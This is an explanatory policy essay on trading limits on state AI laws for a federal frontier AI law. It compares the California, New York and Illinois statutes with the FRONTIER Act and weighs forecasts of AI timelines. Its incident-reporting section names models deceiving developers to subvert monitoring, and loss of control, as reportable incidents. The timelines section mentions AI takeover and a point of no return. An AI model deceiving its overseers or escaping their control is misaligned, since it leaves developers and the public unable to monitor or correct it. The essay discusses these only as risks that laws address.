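# Short AI timelines and the trade of state AI laws for a federal frontier AI law

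## What is being traded: federal rules for frontier AI and limits on state law

The preemption bargain is a proposal for the US Congress to block some state laws on artificial intelligence and, in return, place binding duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Politicians, companies and campaigners have argued over versions of it since 2025. Many people who work on AI safety have short timelines, meaning that they expect AI to transform society within a few years. They disagree about whether that is a reason to accept the trade or refuse it.

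A federal law would bind developers in every state, possibly long before Congress had another chance to act, but it could also stop states from adding their own rules. The question is whether that trade is worth making if transformative AI is close.

In this dispute, AI safety advocates are the researchers, campaigners and policy staff who worry most about catastrophe from the most capable systems, such as help with building a biological weapon or a model that its developer can no longer control, and who want laws that bind frontier developers. They are only one part of the opposition to preemption. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge and the labour federation AFL-CIO among the critics of one preemption clause. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation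 bill* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, objected that the same bill would give up child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws. That objection does not depend on when transformative AI will arrive. The term "safety advocates" also excludes trade associations that want one national rulebook.

### Preemption, and why it takes two parties

Congress and the states make laws on many of the same subjects. Under Article VI of the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption.

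Federal law can preempt state law in two main ways. In conflict preemption, courts set aside a state rule because nobody could obey both it and the federal rule, or because it would obstruct what Congress was trying to do. This requires no special clause in the federal law. Congress can also expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. Suppose federal law gave a company 72 hours to report a serious incident with an AI model, and California gave it 15 days. The company could satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours, so without an express ban both laws would probably stand. An express ban on state incident-reporting rules would remove California's rule anyway, and it would also prevent California from later demanding reports within a day.

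The bargain is about express preemption clauses, which state outright that federal law overrides state law. At a December 2026 panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to ordinary conflict preemption. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wanted one standard that companies could follow in all fifty states. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of those bills are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

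A general and lasting block on state AI laws needs an act of Congress, because a president cannot cancel state laws and federal agencies can preempt them only with power that Congress has given them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and that cut states with "onerous" ones off from certain federal broadband funds, but the order did not repeal the laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed to treat some of them as impliedly preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's reply that the commission had no authority to do so.

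A statute needs the House, the Senate and normally the president's signature. In the Senate, opponents of an ordinary bill can keep debate open until 60 of the 100 senators vote to close it, and neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. Republicans have 53 in the Congress that ends in January 2027. Democrats will have 56 after the November 2026 elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need at least four Republicans to close debate, and a Republican president's signature.

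Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to use it to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal safety duties in exchange, but the Senate removed the moratorium by a vote of 99 to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. After that defeat, people who wanted fewer state laws had good reason to offer something to people who wanted binding rules for developers.

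### What three states already have

California (SB 53), New York (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have each passed a law aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. The laws share most of their design. Each defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and each imposes its heavier duties only on "large" developers, which California defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California counts a risk as catastrophic when a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

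A large developer must write and publish a safety framework that explains how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks, all of which have at their core a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

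These are mostly duties to disclose. The company chooses the risk thresholds, within broad limits, and the state can punish it for failing to publish or for breaking its own commitments. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer state bills.

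The three laws differ on deadlines, audits, whistleblowers and fines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025 | Passed spring 2026, since signed |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Mandatory |
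| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership filings with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the legal news site Mondaq reported in April 2026 in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 would take effect the same day under the state's default rule, which starts an act passed before June on the following 1 January unless the act names another date. There is not yet much evidence of how well any of these measures work.

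State laws that require publication already have some national effect, since anyone in the country can read a framework that California made a company publish. A federal publication requirement would therefore add little, so the case for a federal law has to rest mainly on what the states lack.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The federal side of the trade exists in two versions. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA) for public comment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, which contains a revised version of the draft's frontier safety provisions (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*,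 2026). The bill has not left committee.

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier owes everything that the tier below it owes.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending across the last 36 months | A safety framework; a yearly outside audit; registration; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
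| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending across the last 36 months | Continuous assessment by a licensed auditor |

The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers so far, if its revenue exceeds the low minimum. The computing threshold looks less robust. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run most of the regime, must review the threshold at least every two years but may only raise it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

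A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers decisions to use a model inside the company as well as decisions to release it. Covering internal use matters to people who expect the most dangerous systems to be used inside companies first. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary must issue regulations that set minimum requirements for frameworks, and must then review them every year. The requirements listed in the statute are mainly for information about how a company sets its thresholds and checks its models, and none of them limits how much risk a model may carry. How much this adds to state law therefore depends on the Under Secretary, who could set real safety standards or just issue a template.

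**Incident reports.** Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's monitoring also counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

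The yearly audit for large developers checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the assessment for very large developers checks whether the framework is good enough. Only an "independent verification organization" with a federal licence may carry out the assessment. To get the licence, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its methods. The organization must report at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to answer its recommendations, and the organization then has a week to judge whether the answer is adequate. If the organization concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

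Illinois also requires outside audits, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 315 has no licensing system for the auditors. That makes the licensed assessment one of the clearest federal additions. But auditors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, an enormous judgement with no agreed method. The section also doesn't require developers to follow the auditor's recommendations, although the Under Secretary's regulations could go further. Auditors would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

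Each violation of the transparency and assessment duties would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each further day would count as a new violation. The federal Attorney General could sue, as could any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports. States could therefore help enforce the federal rules even in areas where they could no longer write their own.

The duties would begin at different times, which matters a good deal to anyone with a short AI timeline. The requirement for model reports has no delay. The incident-reporting channel and the main regulations are due within 180 days, and frameworks, yearly audits and registration after one year. Licensed assessments are due a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first auditor with capacity for clients, but the bill sets no deadline for that licence. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to issue the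 regulations and granted a licence the same day, the first very large developer would need its auditor about 18 months after enactment, or later if either step took longer.

### The power to stop a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The three state laws have no counterpart to this power, which would take effect on the day of enactment.

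The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing within the first ten days, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and a decision must follow within 30 days of the request. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings. Unless an order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

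Courts could review a final order, but they could block a provisional one beforehand only on a constitutional claim. Violations would cost up to $10 million per day, and wilful violators could face ten years in prison.

For someone who fears a catastrophe within a few years, this power is probably the most valuable thing on the federal side of the trade. It is also the most discretionary, since the Secretary "may" act but never has to, even when an auditor has warned of danger. The Secretary is a member of the president's cabinet and appoints the Under Secretary, so the power's value depends largely on the administration's willingness to use it.

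Section 8 would also limit federal power. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the government used an export control directive to block non-citizens' access to two Anthropic models. Whether the bill would allow a similar directive would depend on the grounds the government gave.

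### Where the earlier draft differs

GAAIA covers much more than frontier safety, including school curricula and notices of AI-related layoffs. Its rules for frontier developers are simpler than the later bill's and in several respects weaker, as a comparison with the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* shows.

| | GAAIA | FRONTIER Act |
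|---|---|---|
| Who runs the regime | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing Commerce Department office | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Money | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | Registration fees; no sum authorised |
| Line for heavier duties | $500 million in revenue | Revenue and AI spending, in two tiers |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
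| Licensed auditors | For all large developers | For very large developers only |
| Emergency orders | None in the summary | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |

The July bill moved closer to the stricter state laws on incident reporting. It counts a model deceiving its developers as a critical incident, as the state laws do; the Future of Privacy Forum had pointed out that GAAIA's definition left this out. The July bill also dropped whistleblower protection, which matters because regulators often learn about trouble inside a company from employees. The lack of a budget could matter as much, since the Under Secretary would have to write several sets of regulations and license a new profession within months.

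Sources disagree on whether the state frontier laws would survive GAAIA. The Washington Examiner reported that it would not override them. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, concludes that the draft could preempt all three, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects it to affect those laws most. Trahan's office said that they would be "federalized", according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Her office's account deserves more weight than the Examiner's passing line because she sponsored the draft.

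The two versions would also limit state law differently. For three years, GAAIA would block state laws on the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act would block new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, with no end date. In November 2026 Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would let stricter state laws stand, Broadband Breakfast reported.

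## What counts as a short timeline, and what forecasters now say

The first licensed assessment under the FRONTIER Act might come about 18 months after enactment. Whether that is soon enough depends on what AI can do by then. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and a good one gives a probability for each date instead of a single year. There is no agreed number of years below which a timeline counts as "short". For the preemption bargain, it makes sense to call a timeline short if it gives a substantial probability that AI will reach the stated level before the federal duties start, or before the states get their powers back.

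That still leaves open which event. People use the word "timelines" for at least four.

### An automated coder, an AI researcher, general AI and a catastrophe

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose members include Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the "automated coder" arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An automated coder could write all of a company's software and still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running.

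AI that does AI research has to make those decisions too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls such an AI a superhuman AI researcher once a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. Safety advocates watch for this milestone because it could start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors and each generation speeds up work on the next.

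Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no single definition. The AI Futures Project uses the term "top-expert-dominating AI" for a system that matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. A system that one company kept for its own researchers would not meet this definition, however capable it was, although the FRONTIER Act would cover it.

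For a safety law, the most important date is when AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe, which could happen before general AI arrives. A model could help someone build a biological weapon deadly enough to count as catastrophic under California's law, even if it were still bad at ordinary work such as accounting. Losing control of AI altogether would probably require much more capable AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, separates several of these dates, including the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover by AI. A law has to work before the point of no return, which could pass without anyone noticing.

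Few people put numbers on this. Lifland wrote in November 2026 that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee known as roon complained that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others use them to mean something much milder. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to a Japanese news item, HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」* (2026). Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability and strong enough to overthrow governments. The estimate is one person's judgement and assumes that development continues at its current pace.

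Someone can consistently expect one of these events soon and another much later. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2030, but expects AGI only around 2050. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) thread at LessWrong, an online forum, expected the automated coder sooner than Lifland does and top-expert-dominating AI later. Whether such a gap is plausible depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher would quickly produce everything else. Brendan Halstead, one of Lifland's co-authors, allowed in his August forecast that the step from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI could take ten years or more.

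### Why a median is not enough

Forecasters often report a median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. Two people with the same median can disagree about how likely the event is in the next three years, which may be the period a law has to cover.

Suppose a forecaster gives dangerous AI a 20 percent chance of arriving within three years, with a median arrival date of 2040. A proposed safety law would cost society $1 billion. If the AI did arrive within three years, the law would have a one-in-ten chance of preventing a disaster that costs $100 billion. Its expected benefit over those years is 0.2 × 0.1 × $100 billion, or $2 billion, twice its cost. This calculation doesn't use the median, and anyone who looked only at 2040 would have dismissed the danger. If the chance of arrival within three years were 5 percent instead of 20, the expected benefit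 would fall to $500 million, less than the law's cost. These figures are invented, and the real dispute also involves what society would lose if Congress blocked state laws in exchange.

Timelines also tend to have a long right tail, with some probability spread over distant decades. The AI Futures Project says this is partly because it expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly later on, so the wait could be long if the milestone doesn't come during the present boom. The tail makes the median later than the most likely year. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025), their detailed scenario of AI taking over AI research, to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later.

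A headline figure may also rest on a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 as the median year for AGI if it comes before 2100 at all, and they put the chance of that at 80 percent. On the same condition they gave a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, so the date by which the panel thinks AGI is as likely as not falls some years after 2050. (The multiplication is only approximate, since each figure is the median of many people's answers.)

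In August, the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, a condition that matters more for policy (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Halstead gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030. A one-in-three chance of a deliberate slowdown long enough to delay the automated coder past that date would lower the overall probability to 40 percent. A slowdown is a real possibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

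### The forecasts and how they moved in 2026

| When | Whose forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| April | Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Median mid-2030, previously early 2032 |
| April–May | Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, commercially available | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
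| April–May | Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, commercially available | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| August | Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| August | Kokotajlo, as Lifland and colleagues report it | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November | All the authors, Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
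| November | All the authors, Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| November | Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

These rows concern different events under different conditions, so averaging them would be misleading, and the gap between 2027 and 2050 is not a disagreement about the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute also ran its survey six months before the news that led the other forecasters to change their estimates.

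The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later, then earlier. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than the automated coder, was 2030. By the start of 2026, his median for the automated coder was early 2032. In April 2026, he and Kokotajlo both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. The main reason was data on AI "time horizons" from METR, a Berkeley research nonprofit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the horizon takes to double from five and a half months to four.

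In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates only slightly, but it added a method that estimates how much AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 2 means they work twice as fast. The method assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until the uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

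The result is sensitive to the starting value for uplift. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04 as something like a lower bound. With that value and the other guesses unchanged, the forecast date for the automated coder slips to spring 2030. The evidence for today's uplift comes partly from surveys of Anthropic employees, who may well overestimate it, as Kokotajlo acknowledged.

On 5 November, METR published an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by the company's index of benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration and attributed most of it to AI, though human researchers were still in charge of the work.

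Five days later Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward. They estimated that AI alone had sped up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. In August even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, whereas Lifland's earlier median had been around 2030. An AI that could replace every researcher at a company could presumably replace its programmers too, so the April medians for an automated coder no longer reflect the views of the forecasters who made them.

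Movement toward longer timelines was small. The commenter at LessWrong reported slightly longer timelines after thinking harder about the numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute gave no previous AGI forecast to compare with 2050, but its panel raised its estimate of how much AI will matter by 2040. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, where level 8 is comparable to electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI will reach level 9, which is comparable to agriculture, or level 10. This may be the panel's closest equivalent to a forecast of transformative AI.

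The companies have also made statements, but these are hard to compare with probabilities. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), but a target doesn't show how likely the company thinks it is to succeed. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines partly as AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published before METR's investigation, the AI safety research group Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but found it imprecise and thought it unlikely to come true.

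### How much weight the November revisions can bear

Lifland and his co-authors named METR's report as the largest single influence on their new forecast. Outsiders cannot check most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

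The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not be surprised by any overall figure between 1.3 and 3. Employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive with AI as without it, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Either the employees overrate the help they get, or something other than labour, such as computing power, limits progress, or both. The new forecast was also made quickly, and the forecasters warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Their methods give dates for the superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

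The sharpest disagreement is over whether benchmarks measure the right thing. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. Using OpenAI's internal data, he found that the length of real tasks its AI completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. If he is right, a fast-rising index at Anthropic could overstate how close AI is to replacing researchers. But Naam's post contains little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not published the same kind. METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, so both findings could be correct.

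Past accuracy favours the shorter forecasts, at least slightly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, experts expected the longest 80 percent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey had closed. Still, people who underestimated benchmark progress over 18 months are not necessarily too cautious about AGI, which involves far more than benchmarks.

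Mowshowitz thinks that some of the November movement came from people catching up with evidence they already had. He points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report appeared. He also worries that others now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of as one possibility. He advises having plans that would work if it came in 2027 and would not fail if it came later, an approach the evidence supports better than it supports any single date.

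### The chance of arrival within a preemption period

The probability that an event happens during a period is the probability that it happens before the period ends minus the probability that it happens before the period starts. Suppose Congress blocked state laws for the three years GAAIA proposes, from January 2027 to January 2030.

Kokotajlo's April median for the automated coder was mid-2028, 18 months before the preemption period ends, so he gave it a more than even chance of arriving before the period's end. Subtracting the small chance that it arrives before January 2027 would hardly change this. Lifland's April median was mid-2030, six months after the period ends, so he put the chance below half, but probably not far below, because six months is short relative to the spread of his forecast.

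So two members of the same group, with medians two years apart, would answer differently if asked whether an automated coder was more likely than not to arrive while states were barred from acting. But both would give it a large probability, and for the reasons given above, that is more useful to know than which side of 50 percent each was on.

The November forecast changes the answer. If a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, more than half the probability falls in the first year of the period, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The chance of AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, is far below 20 percent within the same three years, since the panel's probability reaches 20 percent only around 2039.

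Both figures forecast capabilities, not the chance of a catastrophe within the period. An automated coder could arrive in 2028 without harming anyone, and a model could help with a biological attack that year before any forecaster in the table thinks AGI has arrived. Forecasting danger also requires a judgement about how a capability leads to harm, and people who share a timeline can disagree completely about that.

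### How long a law takes to start working

A legal duty can prevent only harm that happens after it takes effect, and each stage of lawmaking takes time. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January 2027. Suppose they move quickly and the president signs it, otherwise unchanged, on 1 July 2027.

| Step | Date |
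|---|---|
| Emergency orders and public model reports available | 1 July 2027 |
| Incident-reporting channel and main regulations due | 28 December 2027 |
| Safety frameworks, yearly audits and registration begin | 1 July 2028 |
| First licensed assessment required, if the first licence comes with the regulations | End of December 2028 |

These dates assume that a new office will meet every deadline, though the bill gives it no budget of its own. A slow search for auditors or a lawsuit over the regulations could delay the later steps until 2029 or beyond.

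Under the November forecast, a superhuman AI researcher would more likely than not exist before the first safety framework was due. Under Kokotajlo's August forecast, the chance of one existing would reach 50 percent at almost the same time as the first licensed assessment. Under the expert panel's forecast, an 18-month wait is a small part of the time left before AGI.

State laws also take time to come into force. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after its signing, and New York's law will have taken just over a year. A state that began work on a new frontier law in January 2027 might therefore have it in force by early 2028 if everything went well, about when the federal regulations would be due in the example above.

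If Lifland were right to fear losing control of AI within 3 to 12 months of November 2026, neither route would produce new safety frameworks in time. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power could still matter, but only if Congress passed the bill within months.

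## The argument that short timelines favour accepting a federal law now

A federal frontier law signed in mid-2027 might not require its first licensed assessment until the end of 2028. People who favour an early deal treat that delay as a reason to start soon. Their argument runs:

1. AI may acquire dangerous capabilities before Congress has another good chance to pass a law.
2. Only the federal government can deal with the most serious of those capabilities.
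3. The federal government needs years to build the expertise and legal powers for the job.
4. The politics of AI are turning against frontier safety, so a later deal will probably be worse.
5. An imperfect federal law now is therefore better than holding out for a stronger one, even if states lose some of their powers.

The political reasoning comes mainly from *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. The reasoning about government capacity comes mainly from *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) by Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock would not accept GAAIA as drafted because he thinks it blocks too many future state laws, so someone can agree with the first three premises and still turn down a particular deal.

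### Leicht's political forecast

In autumn 2025, Leicht proposed that Congress block a fairly broad set of state AI laws and pass narrow but strong federal rules on frontier safety, if possible before the midterm elections of November 2026. One of his reasons was the speed of AI progress. The next Congress would not take office until 3 January 2027, which he called a long time away measured in computing power, model generations or progress toward automated software engineering. But he thought the change in politics by then would matter more, so someone who expected transformative AI in 2045 could accept most of his argument.

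He predicted that as voters noticed AI in their lives, they would worry mainly about jobs and children. Public hostility would strengthen safety advocates against "accelerationists", who want rapid AI development with few rules. It would also make both sides less important, because unions, child safety groups and populist politicians would take over the debate. Those groups had helped to defeat the 2025 moratorium, but a union has little reason to use its influence to push for audits of frontier models. If safety advocates added a frontier clause to a popular child safety bill, the bill's sponsors could drop it whenever they needed another vote.

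Leicht also feared the effect of campaign money. Leading the Future, a super-PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), began with $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leicht thought it could scare congressional offices away from safety groups just by mentioning attack ads, but that child safety groups and unions would be less vulnerable because voters already cared about their issues. A rival super-PAC for AI safety soon appeared. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht put the two groups' combined commitments at $150 million and expected them to waste much of it if they fought each other.

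He did not think safety advocates should accept just any deal. A federal copy of California's SB 53 would be too little, since Congress seemed unlikely to override that law anyway. He wanted at least fairly hands-off testing before release, or some light regulation of the companies themselves.

In December 2025, Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* pointed out that preemption without a meaningful federal standard had now failed twice. The coalition against it, which stretched from the Trump ally Steve Bannon to Senator Bernie Sanders, had held together. If preemption keeps losing, safety advocates can wait for a better offer. But Leicht had already argued, before the second defeat, that stalling would stop preemption without producing a frontier safety law. The coalition's success in Congress doesn't rebut his argument, because its members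 have agreed on little beyond what to block.

The claim that later terms will be worse is weaker, and Leicht himself later qualified it. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) expected a brief opening soon after the new Congress meets in January 2027, when few members would be content to do nothing about AI. He also wrote that Democrats could probably get whatever was on offer when he wrote from the next Congress, on better terms. But he doubted that a frontier safety measure would survive on its own, and advised tying it to something voters cared about, such as child safety.

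He expected this opening to close around late 2027, when candidates start preparing for the presidential primaries. If it reopened only after the November 2028 election, the next good chance would come in 2029. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecast, a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive before then. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI forecast, the wait would take up only a small part of the time left before AGI. The first premise therefore depends heavily on the AI timeline, though the political forecast hardly does.

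### Ball's proposal does not rest on a timeline

Leicht built on a proposal by Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration. Ball published it with draft legislative text in *Be It Enacted*, on his site Hyperdimensional. The proposal would require developers that spend heavily on AI research to disclose how they test for and reduce frontier risks. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a "model specification", a document describing how they intend a model to behave, and explain any changes they make for children.

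In return, for three years states could not enact laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. General laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights, would still apply to AI, as would the common law, under which people can sue for harm. The block would end automatically after three years, but the federal disclosure duties would stay.

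Ball gives no date for transformative AI or any other milestone. He thinks frontier models can already help meaningfully with cyberattacks and synthetic biology, but says nobody knows when or how far those risks will materialise. He calls AI "too nascent for novel statute", and his urgency is about stopping state legislatures from regulating too early or regulating the wrong things. The three years are meant to give the country time to work out what rules it wants.

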